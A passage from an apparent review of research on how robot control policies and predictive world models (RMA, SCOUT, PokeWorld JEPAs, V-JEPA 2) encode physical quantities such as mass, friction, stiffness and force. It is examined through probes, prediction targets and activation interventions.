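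A finer test measured how precisely the memory holds cube size. The probe had to choose among eight equal intervals, so guessing would leave 3 bits of uncertainty. Its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and eventually levelled off at around 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely intervals. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that their policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. However, the plateau could also be a limit of the sensors, or of the probe, which the team trained only on states from 4.8 seconds into a run.

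The probe read size more accurately from the memory of policies trained with wider randomisation. Its accuracy was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83% across four block policies, ordered from the narrowest training ranges to the widest. We would expect this from the formula for the gain, since wider ranges make the best action vary more. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer (0.64 days for the first and almost 14 for the third), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wider ranges.

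### The adaptation vector of a walking robot

A policy's recurrent state mixes information about physics with everything else the policy stores. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the method Kumar and colleagues used for their walking robot, puts information about the environment in a separate vector.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies an environment vector *e* of 17 numbers. Three describe the mass and position of a payload, twelve give the strengths of the motors, one gives the friction of the ground and one gives the local terrain height. An encoder network reduces them to eight:

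*z* = encoder(*e*)

The policy receives 30 numbers that describe the robot's current state, the 12 target joint angles it last output, and *z*. It then outputs 12 new target angles. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. The reward increases with forward speed, up to 0.35 m/s, and decreases with mechanical work, hard footfalls and slipping feet, among other things. No part of the reward measures whether *z* describes the environment accurately.

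A real robot has no access to *e*, so the second stage trains an adaptation module to estimate *z* from the last 50 steps of states and commands, which cover half a second:

*ẑ* = module(recent history)

The training loss is |*ẑ* − *z*|², where *z* comes from the simulator's true values. The robot collects training data while walking with the module's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the data include stumbles that a robot with perfect information would avoid.

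Parameters can merge at either stage, which Kumar and colleagues accept because the vector need not match any "ground truth". In the first stage, suppose a heavy payload with strong motors requires the same commands as a light payload with weak motors. The reward is then the same whether or not the encoder gives the two environments different vectors. The second stage can also merge environments because they produce the same history. If a component of *z* is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and the robot's movements are identical in both, the module minimises its squared error by outputting 0.5 for each (assuming they are equally common). This merging can do harm, because the two environments may need different actions.

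In simulation, it seems to have done little harm. The table shows success rates on parameter ranges somewhat wider than those used in training.

| Controller | Information about the environment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True *z* | 76.2% |
| RMA | *z* estimated from history | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | All 17 parameters, estimated from history | 56.5% |
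| RMA without the adaptation module | No estimate from history | 52.1% |

RMA comes within three percentage points of the expert, so half a second of movement contains most of the information in *z* that matters for walking. Estimating the 17 parameters themselves works worse than using no estimate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that explicit estimation is difficult and unnecessary. But the comparison does not show which parameters the encoder merged, and system identification might do better with a loss that gave more weight to the parameters that affect walking most.

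In one real-world trial, the robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, walked onto an oily sheet and began to slip. Two components of the estimated vector changed, and the robot recovered its normal stepping rhythm, with somewhat higher torques. The two components did not return to their earlier values while the robot remained on the oil, so they reflect a lasting property of the surface, or of how the robot walks on it, and not just the moment of slipping. We could call either one a friction variable only if it responded the same way across different payloads and terrains.

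RMA also differs from the Rubik's Cube hand in that its encoder receives friction and payload as inputs. Finding friction in *z* with a probe would show that the encoder had kept this information, but not that the policy had learned it from experience.

### Size and mass during in-hand rotation

*In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to a four-fingered hand that rotates objects on its fingertips. The encoder takes nine numbers that describe an object's position, size, mass, friction and centre of mass, and converts them into eight. The adaptation module estimates those eight from 1.5 seconds of joint positions and commands, without touch or vision. The team trained the system only on simulated cylinders.

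To examine the vector, they ran a real hand continuously and replaced the object every 30 seconds, although objects had never changed during a training run. One component of the estimated vector was higher for objects with a larger diameter, and another was lower for heavier objects. In a two-dimensional map of the whole vector, objects of different sizes and weights fell in mostly separate regions.

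As an irregular object turned, the diameter component varied because the width between the fingertips varied. This current width is probably more useful to the policy for placing the next finger than a fixed measure of the object's size. The variation would count as error in a probe for average diameter.

The separation between size and mass is less certain. Qi and colleagues plotted only two of the eight components, so the other six may also carry information about size and mass. Friction or shape could also affect the two they plotted.

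The average torque in their system rises almost linearly with the object's weight, but this does not require the system to infer mass. The hand uses a position controller like the walking robot's, so torque increases automatically when a heavier object pushes the fingers further from their targets.

As with the walking robot, estimating the physical parameters directly gave worse results. In simulation, the system scored 222 for rotation with the learned vector and 174 with direct estimates of the nine properties. A policy with the true vector scored 234. In tests with heavy real objects, such as fruit and a baseball, the average rotation was 24 radians with the learned vector and 10 with direct estimates. The vector has eight numbers, almost as many as the nine properties, so its advantage is unlikely to come from having fewer numbers to estimate. It more likely comes from training the encoder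 for control, which can make the vector less sensitive to differences between objects that hardly affect the fingers.

### Mass in a ball-balancing policy

Newer policies can receive contact forces as inputs, which makes the origin of any information about mass harder to establish. Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained recurrent policies to balance a ball on a 50-gram plate that rests on four robot fingertips. The policies have no cameras. The researchers varied the contact input, and on the real robot they measured how long the ball stayed on the plate:

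| Contact input | Average time before the ball fell |
|---|---|
| None (joint angles only) | 1.4 s |
| Contact or no contact | 2.0 s |
| Size of the force | 2.4 s |
| Force vector | 4.5 s |
| Contact position | 1.6 s |
| Raw readings from every sensing point | 1.5 s |
| Centre of pressure (force vector and contact position) | 4.6 s |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the force vector, since adding the contact position hardly changes the time. Raw readings contain at least as much information, but they did not help on the real robot. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the sensors were simulated imperfectly and there were many inputs.

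Pan and colleagues analysed the 256 activations that make up the centre-of-pressure policy's memory. A linear probe recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.76 along one axis of the plate and 0.62 along the other. For velocity, the scores were only 0.23 and 0.15. Velocity is relevant to the task, because the reward penalises the ball's velocity relative to the plate. Pan and colleagues think that noise in the contact signals makes velocity difficult to estimate. The policy might also encode velocity nonlinearly, or react to changes in force without computing velocity.

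To study mass, Pan and colleagues recorded 100 runs with each of three balls, weighing 50, 150 and 250 grams. Instead of fitting a probe, they reduced the 256 activations to their two main directions of variation. The points for the three masses overlapped at first and gradually formed separate clusters. The silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, rose during the runs. They interpret this as the policy's state organising itself around mass without supervision.

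The clusters show that the memory differs between masses, but the policy's input differs as well. The plate and ball together weigh about 1 N with the lightest ball and about 3 N with the heaviest. The fingertips support this weight, so the ball's mass can almost be read from their force readings. Averaging these readings over time would be enough to produce separate clusters. The finger joints may also settle at different angles under different loads. A probe on the recent inputs would show how much the recurrent state adds. Pan and colleagues report the mass analysis only for the centre-of-pressure policy. Repeating it with the policy that receives only contact or no contact would also be useful, because that input contains much less information about weight.

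### A belief that changes with prediction errors

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, give their policy a memory that directly affects both its predictions and its actions. Their method, SCOUT, has a belief vector *q* that serves as input to a policy and to a dynamics model. After each attempt at a task, the dynamics model's prediction of the outcome, *f(q, a, o)*, depends on the belief, the action *a* and the observation *o* before it. A separate encoder *E* summarises the actual outcome *o′*. The method then reduces the average prediction error over all attempts so far,

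*L(q)* = mean of |*f(q, a, o)* − *E(o′)*|²,

by taking a few steps of gradient descent on *q* while the network weights stay fixed. The policy uses the new *q* to choose its next action. During training, a second loss compares that choice with the correct action, which the researchers compute from the simulator's hidden values. This loss shapes the networks so that a better prediction also leads to a better action.

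The team tested the belief in three ways. The first test used doors that look closed and ordinary but differ in whether they need a push or a pull and in which side opens. The researchers updated the belief on three failed attempts at one door. They then gave it to the policy for a different door, which had another shape but opened in the same way. Over 236 pairs of doors, they examined the 100 actions to which the policy gave the most weight, and counted how many were in the right direction:

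| Belief given to the policy | Actions in the right direction |
|---|---|
| Not updated | 26% |
| Updated on the same door | 89% |
| Updated on a different door that opens the same way | 91% |

Guessing would give 25%. The result is stronger evidence than a probe score because the researchers changed the vector and the policy's output changed with it. It also shows that the belief does not depend on the shape of the first door. But the belief only had to encode one of four possibilities, and "this door opens by pulling on the right" describes an action as much as a mechanism.

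The second test used a bar with a hidden centre of mass, which the robot had to pick up or push at the right point. A probe with two hidden layers recovered the centre of mass from the belief with an R² of 0.98 for picking and 0.97 for pushing. These high scores are not very surprising, because the correct contact point depends directly on the centre of mass, so the policy needs almost the same number to choose its action. The researchers also took the belief at the moment of a successful attempt and left out failed runs, which favours cases where the belief already indicated the right contact point.

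In the third test, they decoded the centre of mass while a real robot handled a real bar. The decoded position started at the same value in every run and moved towards the true one over successive attempts. With the belief, the robot needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up the bar and 2.9 to push it, compared with 3.3 and 5.6 for a policy without it.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues bears on whether the belief works as a continuous scale. They divided the range of each hidden parameter into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on all five. To slide a brick with unknown friction, the robot needed 3.1 attempts on the trained segments and 3.4 on the others. To pick up the bar, it needed 2.3 attempts on the trained segments and 4.6 on the others. The belief evidently interpolates well between values of friction but less well between positions of the centre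 of mass, even though a probe can decode the centre of mass almost perfectly when training covers the whole range.

### Whether memory follows the effect on the task

SCOUT's door experiments also show that a policy may not learn to use its memory when it can do without it. In many door recordings the door is already partly open, so the current observation makes the right direction obvious. The policy could lower its loss on these examples while ignoring the belief, so the loss did little to make the outcome encoder distinguish between outcomes. The encoder came to give almost the same output for every outcome, which left almost no information for forming the belief. Li and colleagues had to add a loss that made the encoder's output sufficient to reconstruct how the door had moved, which raised the success rate from 73% to 97%.

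The bar and brick tasks did not need the additional loss, because the policy could not choose well without the belief. The outcomes in the door recordings also contained the necessary information, but a policy trained with the action loss alone did not retain it. This is fairly direct evidence that a policy's memory depends on what its task requires, although the door and bar tasks also differ in other ways.

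Most of the other results fit the same pattern. Cube size matters for turning a face and is easy to read from the policy's memory, while cube mass matters less and is hardly readable. The in-hand vector follows the width at the fingertips, which the fingers need, rather than a fixed diameter. The evidence that policies merge parameters is less direct. It is mainly the repeated finding that a vector trained for control works better than estimates of the physical parameters. None of these studies showed that the vector combined two particular parameters. For friction, the evidence comes mostly from behaviour, such as the walking robot's recovery on oil.

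The main difficulty is that a parameter that strongly affects the task usually strongly affects the observations too. A policy that tosses a block needs to account for its mass and gets evidence of the mass from the tosses, while a policy that moves a cube slowly needs the mass less and gets less evidence of it. The ball-balancing policy's weak velocity scores show that relevance to the task is not enough to make a quantity readable. To separate a quantity's relevance from its visibility in the observations, researchers would have to give networks identical recordings and change only what each network has to output.

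## Training experiments that change what the model must predict

Tan and colleagues trained networks on the same recordings but gave them different inputs and prediction targets. The recordings came from PokeWorld, a simulated environment where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness.

### How PokeWorld hides its parameters

Each PokeWorld episode has 64 steps of 0.05 seconds and takes place in a flat, two-dimensional arena with one object. At the start, the simulator draws new physical values for the object. The largest mass is six times the smallest, and the corresponding factors are eight for drag and twelve for stiffness. The object's velocity *v* then follows

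*m* · d*v*/d*t* = contact force − *γmv* + wall force

where *m* is the mass and *γ* the drag coefficient. The contact force has size *k* × *d*^1.5, where *k* is the stiffness and *d* is how far the finger and the object overlap. The simulator also damps the contact slightly.

Each parameter affects a different part of the recording. Away from the finger and the walls, the object's speed decays as *e*^(−*γt*), whatever its mass. Mass matters during contact, when the same push adds 1.2 to the velocity of the lightest object but only 0.2 to that of the heaviest. Stiffness mainly changes the shape of the force peak. In an undamped collision at a given speed, the peak force is about 2.7 times higher for the stiffest contact than for the softest, but the contact is correspondingly shorter. The total push is the same, so the object moves away at almost the same speed and the difference is hardly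 visible on camera.

The simulator outputs a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, and a touch reading. The touch reading includes the highest force within each step, because an average would hide the peak.

### Touch as an input and touch as a target

The models are small JEPAs. Each encodes every step and predicts its own encodings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, given the forces commanded to the finger. All receive the images. Some also receive the finger's motion and the touch reading, and some must also predict the raw values of these signals. The recordings, architecture and amount of training are otherwise the same.

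Tan and colleagues froze each model and fitted linear probes to its state after 16 steps that included contact. The table gives R² averaged over three training runs, with mass and stiffness on a logarithmic scale. The last row gives the recovery reference for the model that receives every signal.

| Receives, besides images | Predicts, besides its own encoding | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
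| Nothing | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger motion and touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | Finger motion and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Finger motion and touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Recovery reference* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A model that had to predict touch without ever receiving it gave a stiffness readout score of 0.43, while one that received the complete touch signal but did not have to predict it did no better than guessing. The conditional-mean argument implies this result, because stiffness changes the average force peak a good deal and the average motion very little. The training method probably adds to the effect. A JEPA's encoder can make the task easier by leaving out a touch signal that is hard to predict, which is not possible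 when the target is the raw touch reading.

To check that contact itself was responsible, Tan and colleagues varied the weight that the touch loss gives to frames in which the finger touches the object. As they lowered this weight from its default of 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The mass readout fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. At zero weight, the model still received touch input and still had to predict touch between contacts, but the frames between contacts contain no information about stiffness. Each result comes from a single training run, but the decline in the stiffness readout is large and steady.

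The same pattern appeared in models that reconstruct pixels instead of predicting an encoding. Stiffness could not be read from a model trained on images alone (a score of −0.01), but it could be read from one that also received and predicted touch (0.57). With the targets fixed, the stiffness score still ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on how strongly training pushed the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution.

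A model can score above the recovery reference. When Tan and colleagues added the true parameters to the targets of the model that receives and predicts every signal, its stiffness readout rose to 0.92, well above the reference of 0.78. The model that received only images also beat its reference, which scored −0.03 using the finger commands and the object's path estimated from the images. The model received whole images, which also show the finger, and how the finger slows on contact may well contain the information the reference lacked.

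It is less certain that the model given touch as an input, but not required to predict it, had lost the information about stiffness. Small nonlinear probes also scored zero for stiffness, but they scored zero for mass too, where the linear probe had reached 0.21. They therefore missed information about mass that was present, and may have missed information about stiffness as well.

### Predicting further ahead

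How far ahead a model predicts also affects what a probe can recover. Tan and colleagues compared image-only models with different prediction heads, the output layers that each make one forecast. One model had heads for predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The control had three heads that all predicted the next step, with the same total loss weight. The table gives R² for the object's position and velocity under a strong and a weak push towards Gaussian encodings.

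| Prediction heads | Position, strong | Velocity, strong | Position, weak | Velocity, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the next step | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| One, also given the next action | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Three, all for the next step | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Three, for 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Extra heads alone helped a little, but most of the improvement for velocity came from longer horizons, which give a difference in velocity time to change the object's position. Drag also takes time to show. The equation of motion implies that an object initially gliding at 0.5 units per second travels 0.025 units in one step at the lowest drag and 0.023 at the highest. Over sixteen steps, the distances are 0.33 and 0.12 units.

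*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) formalizes this point for models that predict the next frame's encoding from the current frame's. The target describes one still image, so the best predictor under squared error doesn't use velocity. A still image also can't specify a goal velocity, so a planner can't use one to require that an object stop at its destination. In the PokeWorld models, velocity was partly readable even with a single next-step head, perhaps because those models receive a history of frames.

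### Forecast dependence

Since a model's predictions may not depend on what a probe can read, Tan and colleagues also measured forecast dependence. They fitted a regression that gives the change in the model's forecast for each unit of a physical parameter, while holding the starting state and the other parameters constant. They did the same for the true outcome in the simulator, then divided the first slope by the second:

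*S* = slope of the forecast ÷ slope of the true outcome

If each extra unit of drag shortens the true glide by 0.10 units and the predicted glide by 0.04, *S* is 0.4. A value of 1 means the predicted glide depends on drag as strongly as the true glide does, 0 means it doesn't depend on drag, and a negative value means it lengthens as drag increases.

The main model, which receives and predicts every signal, had an *S* of 1.04 for drag on free glides. Its forecasts were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened at almost exactly the right rate as drag increased. However, the reference network recovered drag almost perfectly on glides, and a linear probe on the main model was much less accurate.

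The model could produce this result by storing a combination of speed and drag, such as the distance the object has left to travel. That would be enough for the forecast, but a linear probe could not recover drag from it when speeds vary. The model may instead extend the slowdown it has just observed, and a different test favours this explanation. In that test, the finger pushes an object and then withdraws, and the model has to predict the glide before it begins. The main model's *S* for drag was between −0.06 and −0.01 in its three training runs. Pushes contain less information about drag, but the reference network still recovered it from recordings of pushes with an R² of 0.41. The forecasts evidently follow drag while the object is visibly slowing down, but do not carry over a drag value learned earlier in the episode.

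A model trained to predict what Tan and colleagues call coordinate targets failed in the opposite way. These targets are extra quantities computed from the simulator's state and chosen so that each parameter enters them linearly. For drag, the target is the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which equals −*γ* times the elapsed time. A probe recovered drag almost perfectly from this model on glides, but the model wrongly predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

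### Making mass readable without improving the forecast

Tan and colleagues compared the coordinate-target model with a baseline without the extra targets and a model given the true parameters as inputs. All three models also received the object's position and velocity. For mass, the test compared the displacement after a 16-step push with the displacement after no push, from the same starting state. For stiffness, it compared the peak force when the finger pushes with the peak force when it retreats. For drag, it used the release of a pushed object. The squared error of the predicted effect was divided by the squared size of the true effect, so predicting no effect gives an error of 1.

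| Measurement | Baseline | Coordinate targets | Given true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass readout (R²) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, *S* | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass, error | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stiffness readout (R²) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness, *S* | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Stiffness, error | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Drag readout (R²) | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag, *S* | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

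The coordinate targets raised the mass readout from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted pushes depended on mass only a quarter as strongly as the true ones and were no more accurate. Stiffness is the exception because these models must predict peak force, so the stiffness information that a probe finds is also useful for the prediction.

Even the model with the true parameters had an error of 0.65 for pushes. Always predicting the average effect seen in training would give an error of 0.51, so all three models did worse than a constant prediction. A lack of information about mass cannot explain this. To find the cause, Tan and colleagues froze the networks and trained new prediction heads on the same set of simulated pushes. On the coordinate-target network, heads trained to predict the encoding of the future had an error of 0.34, which fell only to 0.33 when the true parameters were added. Heads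 trained directly on the difference that the push makes had an error of 0.19, or 0.15 with the true parameters. The loss used to train the head was therefore the main limit on the forecasts.

Mass mattered little for accuracy in this test. The new heads trained on the push's effect had an error of 0.19 on both networks, although *S* for mass was only 0.06 on the baseline network, compared with 0.60 on the coordinate-target network. An engineer could not have told from prediction error alone which network's forecasts took mass into account.

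### The same comparison on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated the input and target comparison on real robot recordings from RH20T. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one robot arm and tested on 12 tasks absent from training. RH20T has no labels for hidden parameters, so they probed for the force measured at the wrist, at the current moment and 0.4 seconds later.

| Receives | Predicts, besides its own encoding | Current force (R²) | Future force (R²) |
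|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Nothing | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Image | Pose and force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Image, pose and force | Nothing | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Image, pose and force | Pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Image, pose and force | Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The untrained network has the highest score for current force, because its random weights leave the force readings recoverable. The trained model's score of 0.88 therefore shows that training preserved the force signal, but not whether training taught the model to represent force. The same network lost the signal when force was only an input and not a prediction target (−0.16).

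The force scores of touch encoders such as Sparsh need the same untrained baseline. It also reveals when training has removed something.

Future force is a better test of learning because no input contains it. The trained model scored 0.47 on it and the untrained one 0.38. A small network that received only the current force and pose also scored 0.38, and one trained directly on the raw sensor history scored 0.46. Training therefore modestly improved the model's ability to predict future force, bringing it to about the level that the raw history allows.

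In the model that received force without predicting it, a readout of whether force would soon rise above 10 N still had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 in the model that also predicted force. The first model seems to have kept the information it needed to anticipate contact but lost the force's magnitude.

In the simulation, predicting touch was enough to make stiffness readable from images alone, but on the RH20T robot data, the model that received only images and predicted force scored below zero. The small greyscale images probably contain too little information about force for predicting it to help, which agrees with the low scores that Tristram and colleagues found for much larger video models. On a second robot arm, the model that received and predicted force was again the only one with a positive score on new tasks, but its score was lower than on the first arm (0.56).

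These experiments used small models, with about five million parameters, and PokeWorld is two-dimensional with only three physical parameters that vary. Larger models might make more of the physics readable without special targets. Tan and colleagues suggest testing models that have a separate variable for each episode's hidden properties and would have to infer those properties to make predictions.

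### Adding physical state to the targets

Two other groups also found, in three-dimensional simulations, that a better readout doesn't guarantee better predictions or plans. Both started from LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained on images and actions. The quantities they added to the targets are mostly visible, such as positions and joint angles, so the experiments are better evidence about the role of targets than about hidden quantities such as force.

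In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 22 combinations of objects and tabletop tasks. One version had to output the position and orientation of every object, and the state of the gripper, from its current encoding. Another had to output the same quantities for the next step. The version they propose has a second encoder, which receives the simulator's physical state during training. Its predictor must forecast the future encodings of both the images and the physical state from the history of either one. They discard the second encoder after training, so the finished model uses only images.

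To test how predictable each encoding was, they froze the image encoder, trained a new predictor and ran it for 20 steps on its own output. The drift in the table is the predictor's error divided by the error of assuming that nothing changes.

| Training | Object position (R²) | Drift | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Plus output of the current state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
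| Plus output of the next state | – | 0.386 | 54.4% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |
| JEPA-x with mismatched recordings | 0.958 | 0.540 | 3.6% |

Training the model to predict the current state made position slightly easier to read and changed nothing else. Position was already readable at 0.978, so this target could add little. Training it to predict the next state did not help either. Wen and colleagues point out that the current state accounts for about 99% of the next one, so a model can predict the next state well without learning much about change. But a version that had to predict only the change also failed to improve on the baseline, with a success rate of 51.3%.

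JEPA-x improved both drift and planning without changing the position score. A version that only had to give an image and its matching physical state similar encodings still reached 72.6% in planning, with a drift of 0.158, so most of the planning gain did not require prediction across the two encodings. Lower drift did not always improve success. On a separate pushing task, JEPA-x reduced drift from 0.399 to 0.258, but its success rate stayed at about 94%.

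Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, found that a probe could hardly recover the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis from LeWorldModel's encoding of a single image (a correlation of at most 0.11). They then trained the model to also predict the robot's current state from one encoding and the change in joint angles from a pair of encodings. The correlation for rotation rose to 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. After 150 steps of simulated movement, the error in predicted encodings was 67% lower than the baseline's. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%, with 50 trials per task.

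The two targets had different effects. The table gives the average correlation for linear probes of the robot's state, and planning success on a cube-moving task after briefly training the planner.

| Added targets | State probe | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| Current state | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Joint-angle change | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% |

The state target alone produced nearly all the gain in the probe score and almost none of the gain in planning, while the target for joint-angle change did the reverse. This resembles the JEPA-x result, but the planner's design partly explains the pattern. Yan and colleagues' planner takes the current and goal encodings and outputs an action, which is very close to estimating the change in joint angles between two encodings. When they trained a policy on a different set of tasks, each target alone gave a success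 rate of about 80%, compared with 77.7% with neither and 85.3% with both.

### Touch in models that plan

Planning success is less direct evidence of what a model has learned. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that a model can earn a good task reward despite poor predictions, and that the predictions of models trained on images diverge from the true movement within 0.6 simulated seconds. In contact-heavy tasks, success rates still show whether touch contributes something that vision lacks.

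*ContactWorld* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed only the sensor data and kept the predictor, training procedure and planner fixed. The 12 simulated tasks involved inserting, screwing, separating or searching for objects. Average success was 20.7% with a wrist camera, 22.0% with a front camera and 32.1% with a point cloud, a set of coloured points in three dimensions. Adding a map of contact forces to the point cloud raised average success to 36.1%, the best result. Adding images from the same simulated touch sensor lowered it to 30.7%, and adding depth maps lowered it to 30.2%.

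Neither probe accuracy nor prediction error was a reliable guide to how well these models performed. Linear probes recovered the gripper's position relative to its target from the wrist-camera model, but on the front-camera model their typical error was larger than that of a constant guess. The front-camera model still planned slightly better. With point clouds, adding touch images slowed the growth of prediction errors the most, but the robot succeeded less often.

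Force maps helped more on real robots. On four tasks with 30 trials each, robots succeeded in 31.7% of trials with a point cloud alone, 45.0% with touch images and 55.8% with a map of how the same sensor's gel had deformed. This map records depth and sideways displacement, which are related to force but not measured in newtons. The form of the touch data therefore affects success even when the sensor is the same.

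ContactWorld doesn't separate the effect of touch as an input from its effect as a target, because the model has to predict the future encoding of whatever sensor data it receives. Zhang and colleagues could show only that touch did more than improve how the planner scored actions. On four of the simulated tasks, adding touch raised the success rate from 32.3% to 39.5%, and the rate was still 38.6% when the planner compared only the visual part of each prediction with the goal.

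*TacDyn-WAM* (2026) tests a model that generates robot actions, predicts touch, and uses a memory to supply information about current touch. Removing only touch prediction lowered average success by 13.6 percentage points, to 67.9%, while removing only the memory lowered it by 10.2 points. Prediction mattered most in tasks where the contact pattern rotates, such as inserting a tube, and current touch mattered most for recognising what the robot had grasped.

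Training a model to predict touch can also lower its success rate. The rate was 62.0% when the model predicted touch in an encoding designed for reconstructing pixels, which was lower than with no touch prediction. It was 74.0% with features from the image encoder DINOv2 and 81.5% with an encoding made for touch.

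## Changing the activations to see what the model uses

Tan and colleagues made mass easier to read from their PokeWorld models without making the forecasts of a push more accurate. Changing a network's activations tests more directly whether its output depends on what a probe can read. Researchers have done this for the direction of motion in video encoders, vortices in simulated fluids, and the speed and goals of robot arms. None of these experiments changed contact force, so they give only indirect evidence about it, by showing how networks represent and use other quantities.

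### Four kinds of intervention

Let *h* be the activations at one layer, and let *u* be the direction that a probe uses to read some quantity, scaled to length 1. The readout is then *u·h*. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and projecting out removes the part of *h* that lies along it:

steering: *h′* = *h* + *αu*

projecting out: *h′* = *h* − (*u·h*)*u*

In an example with only two activations, *h* = (5, 5) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8) give a readout of 7. Steering with *α* = 2 changes *h* to (6.2, 6.6) and the readout to 9. Projecting out *u* instead changes *h* to (0.8, −0.6) and the readout to 0. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the changed activations.

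Projecting out a direction is one form of ablation. Researchers can also ablate a larger component, such as a whole layer, by setting its output to zero or to its average. In activation injection, they record a layer's activations during one run and write them over the activations of another run. Injection requires no probe, but it transfers everything the recorded activations contain.

| Intervention | What it adds to a probe |
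|---|---|
| Projecting out a direction | Whether the output needs the information along that direction |
| Ablating a component | Whether the output needs something that the component computes |
| Steering | Whether more of the supposed quantity changes the output in the expected way |
| Injection | Whether the activations at one layer are enough to determine the output |

In the example, steering raised the readout by exactly 2 because *u* has length 1, and the same would happen in an untrained network. The test is informative when the researcher measures something that this arithmetic does not determine, such as the network's forecast or the robot's movement. Repeating the test with a random direction of the same length shows whether the effect is specific to *u*.

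### Where motion becomes readable in a video encoder

Joseph and colleagues combined probes with interventions on three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and on VideoMAEv2 to test whether the models use compact, reusable variables or distributed, task-specific ones.

The experiments used two main sets of videos. The first, IntPhys, contains matched pairs of possible and impossible events, where the impossible version shows an object vanishing, a cube turning into a cone, or a path reversing. The second shows a simulated ball rolling across a plain floor in one of eight directions, at constant speed or with constant acceleration.

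The team fitted linear probes at every layer to activations averaged over the whole clip. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible events was near 50% (chance) in the early layers. It rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAEv2, but not reliably in the smaller versions. The force correlation that Tristram and colleagues measured in a later V-JEPA model also rose towards the middle layers.

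In the ball videos, probes could recover speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could recover direction reliably only from that depth, about a third of the way through the model. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, which gives no support to the idea that the model works like a physics engine built in stages, computing velocity first and then deriving acceleration from its changes.

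Joseph and colleagues tested whether the rise simply reflected greater depth, which could help with any task. They repeated the measurements for counting objects, classifying still images and classifying everyday actions on video, and none of these showed the same pattern. The pattern did appear for detecting shuffled video frames, a task that also depends on how the scene changes over time.

### Whether two tasks share one variable

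Because direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, the encoder might use the direction of motion to determine whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues therefore compared the directions in activation space that the probes used for each task. They measured principal angles, which are 0° when two sets of directions coincide and 90° when they are perpendicular. Between the early layers and the last four layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, the average angle was roughly 69° to 75° for direction and plausibility, and about 80° to 83° for speed and plausibility.

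These angles are about as large as chance would produce. The encoder has 1,024 activations per patch, so two unrelated sets of directions are usually almost at right angles. A random subspace as large as the motion-direction subspace would capture 6% to 13% of the plausibility subspace, and the measured overlap was 7% to 13%. In the last four layers the average angle falls to about 52°, but the motion-direction subspace has 400 dimensions there, so the 39% overlap also matches chance (400/1,024 is 0.39).

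Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not reuse direction to judge plausibility. The angles between the probes are good evidence that the two sets use different features, but weaker evidence against reuse. A network can compute an answer from a variable and then store the answer along a different direction in its activations. For example, a gripper model could compare grip force with 8 N and store the result as a separate yes-or-no feature for crushing. The probes for force and crushing could then be at right angles even though the network computed crushing from force.

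The researchers intervened on attention. A more direct test would project out the direction subspace at the layer where it first appears, then check whether plausibility still becomes readable in later layers.

### Suppressing local attention

In a transformer, each patch of the video takes in information from other patches through attention heads, which assign a weight to every patch and add up the contributions. In the layers about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, some heads draw mostly on patches that are nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues set the weights on nearby patches to zero in these layers and rescaled the remaining weights.

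The table shows probe scores after this ablation. A time step covers two frames.

| Nearby attention removed | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (accuracy) | Image classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
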